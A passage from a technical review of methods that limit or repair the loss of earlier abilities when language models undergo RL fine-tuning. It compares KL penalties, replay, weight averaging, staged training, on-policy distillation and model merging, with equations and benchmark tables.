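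Real and random text also protected different skills. On further benchmarks, the run with real anchors kept its ability to read text in images, which the curated set covers, but lost 6.5% on understanding diagrams, which the set leaves out. The CFA run kept its ability to understand diagrams but lost 7.4% on reading text in images.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a limit to CFA for skills close to the new task. They distinguish collateral drift, which the new task doesn't need, from interference, where learning the new task requires changing something an old skill also uses. Redefined arithmetic is an extreme case of interference, since the model can't learn the new meaning of "+" without changing what it does with "+". Random tokens can suppress the collateral drift, but protecting the old meaning takes examples that show when it should apply. Their main experiments hardly test this limit,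 because the spatial reasoning benchmark, which is the closest to Navigation, improved under every method they tried.

### Drift in how the model predicts the question

Zhou and colleagues found drift that the usual KL log omits. A language model assigns probabilities to the text of both the question and the response. RL scores only the response, but the same weights produce both sets of predictions. During GRPO on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and a $\beta$ of 0.01, KL on the responses stayed nearly flat while KL on the questions kept rising.

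They then moved the penalty from the responses to the questions. Their full method, ERPO, also gives more weight in training to questions that were typical for the starting checkpoint. The last column shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over sampling temperatures up to 1.0; the model scored 44.4% before RL.

| Penalty | Question KL | Response KL | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On responses (GRPO) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 68.8% |
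| On questions | 0.004 | 0.10 | 80.9% |
| On questions, with reweighting (ERPO) | 0.083 | 0.073 | 78.7% |

Response KL remained low even without a penalty on it, so penalising drift on the questions also seems to have limited drift on the answers to some degree. The formal definition of question KL averages over questions the model itself would generate, but the training code uses the fixed training questions. In practice, the method compares the two models on text that the policy didn't write, which makes it resemble anchoring.

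The gain in accuracy may look larger than it is because the comparison stops at step 240, where a detailed log shows GRPO's accuracy dropping from about 75% to 58.4%. With 16 responses per question instead of eight, GRPO scored 75.2% and ERPO 77.8%. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, GRPO got worse after about step 400, first at high temperatures and then at all of them, while ERPO declined less.

The tests, all in mathematics, show that response KL can look normal while the model's predictions on other text change a great deal, and that limiting this change can make training more stable. It is still unknown whether limiting it would also preserve the model's ability to translate or its tendency to say "I don't know".

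### Preparing the model before it drifts

A developer can also make an ability harder to lose before later training begins. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes this approach under the name FRPO. Ordinary RL maximises the reward of the policy itself. FRPO maximises the lowest reward found among policies within a certain KL distance $\rho$, on the assumption that later fine-tuning might produce any of them:

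$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi':\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r(x,y)].$$

Two policies with the same average reward can differ on this measure. Suppose every response from one policy scores 0.8, while the other policy scores 1 on 80% of its responses and 0 on the rest. A shift of about 0.1 nats can raise the second policy's share of zero-scoring responses from 20% to 40%, which lowers its average reward to 0.6. The first policy's average stays at 0.8 however probability shifts among its existing responses. Ordinary RL's objective rates the two policies equally, while FRPO's rates the first higher.

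The paper reports that models trained this way for safety stayed safer during later fine-tuning, with little loss of performance on the later task. The method suits a developer who controls the earlier stage and can write a reward for whatever needs protecting. It does not directly protect abilities without such a reward, and the guarantee no longer holds if later training moves the policy further than $\rho$ on the original prompts.

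### Where a penalty has to act

CPO gave the strongest protection over a sequence of tasks, and CFA gave the strongest in single runs. Both aim to preserve behaviour beyond the current RL prompts. The skills CFA protected survived without any practice, which qualifies the omitted-data view. Leaving a skill out of the data may expose it to damage, but the damage comes from changes to the shared weights, and a developer can prevent much of it without adding the skill back to the data.

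None of these papers includes an experiment that changes only the text the penalty is applied to. Such an experiment would start several RL runs from one checkpoint, with the same reward, algorithm and KL estimator, and apply the penalty to the RL prompts, the old tasks' prompts or random text. Each version would need several seeds and a range of penalty coefficients, so that researchers could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Repeating the runs with the two arguments of the KL swapped would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the KL's direction.

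If the three versions lost equally little at the same level of new learning, the benefit would come from limiting change in general, and the ordinary penalty would only need better tuning. If the penalty on the RL prompts protected much less, the problem would be where it is applied. The experiment should also include an ability that the reward discourages, such as admitting ignorance. A penalty on unrelated text has no obvious way to preserve that ability, since the reward keeps discouraging it on the RL prompts, where the model is still free to change.

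## Whether earlier data, teachers or weights restore lost abilities

If RL damages skills because its training data leaves them out, adding data for those skills should prevent or repair the damage. Developers have tried this, and they have also used the earlier model as a teacher or blended its weights into the new one. If a remedy works, that is some evidence for the explanation behind it, but a remedy can work without acting on the cause. For instance, adding unanswerable problems restored "I don't know" answers, but it changed both the prompts and the reward, so the original loss could have come from either the omitted data or the reward.

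### Two early remedies

When InstructGPT lost ground on public benchmarks, its developers mixed pre-training text into the RL stage, a method they called PPO-ptx. It adds a second term to the KL-penalised objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

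The new term is the ordinary pre-training objective on texts $z$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the RL part and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the log-probability of the old text. One small update of size $\alpha$ changes that log-probability by about

$$\alpha\big(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\gamma\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\big).$$

Suppose the dot product is −0.3 and the squared length is 1. RL alone then makes the old text less probable. A $\gamma$ of 0.3 cancels that drop, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the text more probable than before.

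The added term is never negative, regardless of why the dot product is negative, so it would offset damage from a bad reward as well as damage from missing prompts. The success of PPO-ptx is therefore consistent with the omitted-data view but does not favor it over other explanations. The method also needs a sample of the pre-training text, which a developer who starts from someone else's model rarely has, and every update has to process that text as well as the RL responses.

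Averaging weights needs no data at all. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before RL and $\theta_{\text{RL}}$ the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_{\text{RL}}, \qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

Keeping only part of the change from training can preserve most of the gain in reward while avoiding most of the damage to old skills. Suppose the reward has almost levelled off by the end of training, so that a fraction $a$ of the change gives $1-(1-a)^2$ of the gain, while the damage starts slowly and grows as $a^2$. Keeping half the change then gives 75% of the gain and 25% of the damage.

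Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight change, LoRA and distillation from the starting checkpoint. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skills than nearly all the alternatives. Most of the runs used a simple method related to RL, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and trains on the one that the reward model scores highest. Tests with PPO led to similar conclusions.

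Lin and colleagues also tried replaying pre-training data. Even with four times as much replayed data as alignment data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the sample, about 0.01% of the pre-training data, was too small. If so, replay is hardly a workable fix for skills that came from pre-training, because no sample of practical size contains them all.

They suggest that averaging works because the two models rely on partly different features, and that combining them helps most where the old and new tasks share features. Averaging only the lower layers of the network improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, so a refined version gives each part of the network its own value of $a$. Averaging requires only storing two checkpoints and testing several values. However, it does little to identify the cause of a regression, because it partly reverses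 every change that training made.

### Replaying general data

Phan and colleagues' method, RECAP, mixes general data into RL on reasoning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on a reasoning dataset while replaying data on locating objects and reading text in images. In the table, LISA tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a question refers to, OCRBench v2 tests reading text, and the last two columns test reasoning about images.

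| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| With general data, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| With general data, RECAP weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

General data with equal weights was enough to remove the regression on LISA. It also reduced the gains in reasoning, so the model may have kept more partly because it learned less. RECAP avoided that cost by adjusting how much each objective counts during training. For objective $k$, let $\mu_k$ be its average loss over a recent window of steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ its average over the window before, and $\sigma_k$ a measure of how much it fluctuates. The weight is

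$$\lambda_k=\frac{K e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T=5$. The aim is to stop spending effort on easy rewards, such as the one for correct formatting, once the model has learned them.

The formula lowers, rather than raises, a replayed skill's weight as the model forgets it. If the loss on that skill rises from 1.0 to 1.25, the first part of $s_k$ falls to 0.8. The weights also differ very little late in training. By then, Phan and colleagues report, most losses have levelled off and the most volatile objective has a second part of about 0.3. With $T=5$, that objective gets only about 6% more weight than a perfectly steady one. It is hard to see how such a small difference would add almost 5 points on MathVerse. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show how much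 of the gap is chance.

The LISA score's recovery is good evidence for the omitted-data view, because the reasoning data and its reward stayed the same. But practising a skill during RL does not guarantee that the model keeps it. The replayed data included text in images, yet with equal weights the text-reading score still ended slightly below the starting checkpoint's. In another run, with half as much general data as reasoning data, it fell to 35.5, lower than with no replay.

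A developer can also replay the instruction data that shaped the starting checkpoint, if that data is public. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes doing this with Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. The project taught the model Welsh, British customs and how to use a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples were included to preserve old abilities. Some came from Nvidia's original instruction data, and the unmodified model wrote others in response to general prompts. The finished model scored 90.2% on IFEval, the same as before, and 94.0% on GSM8K, up from 93.6%.

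Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so these scores don't show that replay was necessary. Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter model give some idea:

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| New data only | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| New data and the model's own earlier responses | 88.2% | 81.1% |

Replay restored most of the lost instruction following and none of the lost mathematics. The replayed responses came from chat and instruction-following prompts, so this roughly fits the omitted-data view. But Drayson also changed other settings between the runs. All the training was SFT with LoRA, so the result is evidence about forgetting in general more than about RL. The method needs little compute. The full run took a little over nine hours on eight GPUs, not counting the time to generate the replayed responses.

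### Replaying the model's own successes

General data brings back prompts that RL left out. Shen and colleagues instead replay correct responses that the policy wrote earlier in the same run. The prompts for those responses were already in the RL data, so a benefit couldn't come from adding missing prompts. Their method therefore tests the view that RL narrows its own training data.

They add one term to the GRPO objective:

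$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,o^+)}\Big[\frac{1}{|o^+|}\sum_{\ell}\log\pi_\theta(o^+_\ell\mid q,o^+_{<\ell})\Big],\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

Here $o^+$ is a stored correct response to prompt $q$, so the new term is ordinary SFT on past successes. If the method sampled stored responses at random, it would mostly replay easy prompts, which produce the most successes. It therefore picks prompts in proportion to

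$$\big(1-\tilde p(q)\big)\,\min\Big(1,\frac{t-\tau(q)}{H}\Big).$$

The success rate $\tilde p(q)$ comes from the last group of responses to the prompt, $t$ is the current step, $\tau(q)$ is the step at which the method last replayed the prompt, and $H$ is the number of steps in an epoch. A prompt that the model last solved once in eight attempts has a weight of 0.875, and one it solved seven times in eight has a weight of 0.125. Replaying a prompt sets its weight to zero, and the weight then rises back over one epoch, so the method doesn't keep replaying the same prompt because of an old, low success rate.

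Each cell of the table gives the result of standard RL, then the result with replay. The table leaves out Cryptarithm, where replay kept the run from stalling, as described earlier.

| Task and model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Attained gain (points) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5 3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 17.2 / 13.4 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
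| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 15.1 / 9.3 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 28.2 / 22.1 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 38.7 / 37.1 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 30.6 / 27.9 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 45.8 / 42.4 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

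In mathematics and programming, replay reduced the gains as well as the losses. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached lower peaks, gaining 22.1 points instead of 28.2, but it then lost 13.0 fewer points and finished with a pass@1 6.9 points higher than without replay. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 63.6% of the mathematics problems within 64 attempts. Training with replay left it within a point of that score, while standard RL left it almost 10 points below.

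Shen and colleagues also added replay to the SFT copies that trained on RL's successes in their original order. This raised Qwen2.5's pass@64 on mathematics by 7.2 points, compared with 7.5 for shuffling the order. Replay can therefore undo most of the harm that the order does to pass@64, which helps to explain why it works. But it cut the unrecovered loss by only 1.7 points, compared with 4.3 for shuffling.

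The other experiment used past rewards but not past responses. It calculated each advantage from a longer record of rewards for the prompt, so a group of responses that were all right or all wrong could still give a signal. On programming tasks this raised pass@1 above standard RL's, but the model forgot more and had a lower pass@64 than with replay. The missing signal therefore seems to be only part of the problem, and a model also benefits from seeing its old solutions again.

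Replay also gives the model extra supervised training on correct answers to hard prompts, which could raise scores even if the model had forgotten nothing. On the logic puzzles, the replay run reached standard RL's final pass@1 about 3,300 gradient steps earlier. A useful control would apply the same extra training only to the current batch's successes. Any remaining advantage for stored responses would then come from protecting old solutions.

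This remedy needs storage for the responses and one more small batch per step, but no outside data or extra generation. It also kept training stable at learning rates where standard RL collapsed. It can't protect an ability that the RL prompts never exercise, such as translation, or the ability to solve a problem that the policy has not yet solved during the run.

### Ordering the RL stages

A developer who wants several skills from RL can train them one after another, in an order chosen so that later stages do little harm to skills learned earlier. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this at Nvidia in *Nemotron-Cascade*, with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, the stages ran from general to specialised: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software repair. They used GRPO with one update per batch and no KL penalty. The table tracks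 the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long passage of reasoning.

| After this stage | Arena-Hard (chat) | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
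| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The finished model beats the SFT model on every test in the table. After the instruction-following stage, the losses are all below 2 points. This is some evidence against the omitted-data view, because hundreds of RL steps on mathematics and programming hardly affected chat quality.

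Wang and colleagues give several reasons for expecting little forgetting. The model generates its own training responses, so old behaviour keeps appearing as long as it earns reward. RL also maximises an average reward instead of copying exact tokens, so the model can keep whatever already works. The different rewards are mostly compatible, since shorter and more accurate answers are better in nearly every domain. They also kept the prompts for different stages separate and put the specialised stages last, so that general training would not overwrite specialised skills.

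The first of these reasons applies less widely than it seems to, because during a mathematics stage the model writes only about mathematics, so its way of writing a letter never appears in the samples and earns no reward. In the argument about separate prompts, Wang and colleagues expect a stage to do less harm to a skill when the stage's prompts are unlike those that call for the skill, which is the opposite of the omitted-data view.

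The largest loss in the table, a 20.7-point drop in the IFEval score after RLHF, supports them. They attribute it to RLHF prompts that resembled IFEval's and a reward model whose preferences conflicted with strict instructions. In an early experiment, they also left mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage, where the reward model judged answers less reliably than a checker would, and the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%. In both cases, RLHF trained the model on the kind of task it got worse at, but with the wrong reward.

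The conflict ran in the other direction too. The instruction-following checker gave full marks to a badly written summary as long as it was under the word limit, and this lowered the quality of chat. For the models that always reason before answering, the researchers changed the reward to

$$r=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat R) & \text{if the response follows the instructions,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

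where $\hat R$ is the reward model's score compared with the rest of the group and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. A response of average quality that obeys the instructions earns 1.5, and a brilliant one that breaks them earns nothing. For the model in the table, they instead ran this stage only on answers without long reasoning.

The effect of the stage order is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues say that swapping the RLHF and instruction-following stages gave much worse results, but they give no figures. They also report no run that mixed all the domains together with the same amount of training. The stage after the IFEval drop trained directly on instruction following, so the recovery doesn't show that order prevents forgetting. Ordering the stages requires no data from before RL, but each skill needs its own prompts and scorer, and an early stage can still damage skills that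 a later one has to restore.

### Using the earlier model as a teacher

Nvidia's next version, Nemotron-Cascade 2, added a stage to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the current model, the student, writes a response and a teacher scores every token:

$$A_t=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the advantage is −1.10. The sum of these advantages over a response, averaged over responses the student writes, equals minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. When the teacher is the starting checkpoint, the method therefore reduces the same quantity as the usual KL penalty, but the developer can choose prompts on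 which the model got worse, and there is no reward term to counteract the reduction.

With several teachers, each prompt goes to the teacher best at that kind of task. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) used two teachers in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. The original model was the teacher for general prompts, and a frozen copy of the specialised model was the teacher for prompts from its own domain. Only the original developer had the original training prompts, so the researchers used 10,000 public prompts instead.

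Averaging the two teachers' gradients worked poorly because the gradients usually conflicted. The CaMOPD method instead makes three updates towards the general teacher and then one towards the specialist. Within each batch, it trains only on the responses where teacher and student disagree most, using enough of them to cover 80% of the total disagreement.

*Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a student rarely generates the tokens it most needs to learn because it gives them a low probability. The paper's method, UCMOPD, samples extra responses at a higher temperature and keeps those with strong enough positive signals. It then tends to discard updates that would suppress a token that is plausible under the teacher or reinforce one that is implausible.

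Both groups work at the video company Kuaishou and tested the same two cases. One was a 4-billion-parameter model trained for role-play with SFT, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter model trained for medicine with SFT and then RL. The table gives average scores before specialisation, after it, and after recovery.

| Method and model | General tests: before / specialised / recovered | Domain tests: before / specialised / recovered |
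|---|---|---|
| CaMOPD, role-play | 53.4 / 30.9 / 49.1 | 30.9 / 41.1 / 45.0 |
| CaMOPD, medicine | 53.4 / 41.0 / 45.8 | 48.1 / 54.5 / 54.7 |
| UCMOPD, role-play | 56.9 / 41.1 / 54.4 | 30.9 / 41.1 / 45.0 |
| UCMOPD, medicine | 59.5 / 50.0 / 55.9 | 56.5 / 61.0 / 61.0 |

The two groups used different sets of tests, so their averages aren't directly comparable. Each method recovered more than 80% of the role-play model's loss. On the medical model, the only one that had been through RL, CaMOPD recovered 39% and UCMOPD 62%. The medical model's largest loss was in instruction following, where its IFEval score fell from 84.7% to 49.0% during specialisation, then recovered to 59.9% with CaMOPD and 71.5% with UCMOPD.

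Recovery did not lower the average scores for specialised skills, but some individual test scores fell. Chen, Ou and colleagues measured medical skill on two benchmarks. Liu, Ou and colleagues added a third, PubMedQA, which consists of questions about research abstracts, and found that CaMOPD lowered the score from 73.8% to 68.8%. A rival method lowered it to 54.1%, while UCMOPD left it at 73.7%. CaMOPD also lowered the medical model's score on creative writing, a general skill that specialisation had left intact, by 4.6 points.

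Distillation needs a copy of the earlier model, a set of suitable prompts, and new responses from the student throughout training. It doesn't need the original data, or even prompts that closely match it. But the teacher supplies the lost behaviour directly, so recovery gives almost no evidence about whether missing data, a bad reward or SFT removed it. Recovery also doesn't show whether the student still had the ability in some form. A researcher could test this by distilling the same teacher into a similar model that never had the ability and comparing how quickly the two models learn.

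### Repairing at the end, protecting along the way, or merging

In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) compared several of these remedies on one model. The 1.5-billion-parameter student learned logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following in turn, each from a public expert model. Other developers had trained all five experts starting from the same student, four of them with RL. Qiu used distillation at each stage, so the results concern forgetting between stages more than forgetting caused by RL.

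| Approach | Models to keep | Extra training steps | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stages, no protection | None | 0 | 42.9 |
| Old prompts in every stage, taught by the previous version of the student | Previous version | 70 | 49.0 |
| One recovery stage at the end, taught by the version saved after each stage | All five versions | 35 | 48.6 |
| Plain average of the five experts' weights | A running average | No training | 45.1 |
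| TIES merge of the five experts | All five experts and the student | No training | 52.3 |

Replaying earlier domains during each stage and repairing old skills in a recovery stage at the end worked equally well, within the noise. With $b$ steps of replay for each earlier domain in every stage, $K$ stages need $bK(K-1)/2$ replay steps in total. At $b=7$, that is 70 steps for five domains and 315 for ten. The recovery stage grows only in proportion to the number of domains, from 35 steps to 70, but the developer has to store every version of the model until the end. Both methods lowered the score on the newest skill, instruction following, by about a point.

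Part of what the remedies restored was the format of answers. After the mathematics stage, the unprotected student's score on a reasoning test fell from 46.7% to 35.6%, mainly because it had begun to put answers in a box while the scoring program looked for a line containing "answer:". A remedy that brings back the old format will therefore raise the score even if reasoning has not improved.

Merging avoids the sequence altogether. Each expert $k$ differs from the student by a weight change $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_0$, and a plain average gives

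$$\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\tau_k.$$

If five experts changed different weights, averaging them leaves each skill with only a fifth of the change it needs. TIES, an established merging method, reduces this dilution. It drops each expert's smallest changes, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight mostly increase or decrease it, and averages only the changes in that direction.

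The TIES merge scored more than 3 points higher than every model Qiu trained. Five sets of changes, most of them from RL, could evidently share one small network without much conflict. The forgetting in the unprotected sequence was therefore not an inevitable result of fitting these skills into the same weights. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that updates for different tasks overlap very little, though their model was large and this one is small.

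The conditions were unusually good for merging because every expert started from the same checkpoint and changed little from it. The size of each change was at most 0.5% of the size of the student's weights. Even so, the average can hide a serious failure. When Qiu merged the experts one at a time, as a developer would if the experts arrived over several months, the average was still 50.4, but a safety classifier rated as safe only 19.6% of the model's responses to one set of harmful requests.
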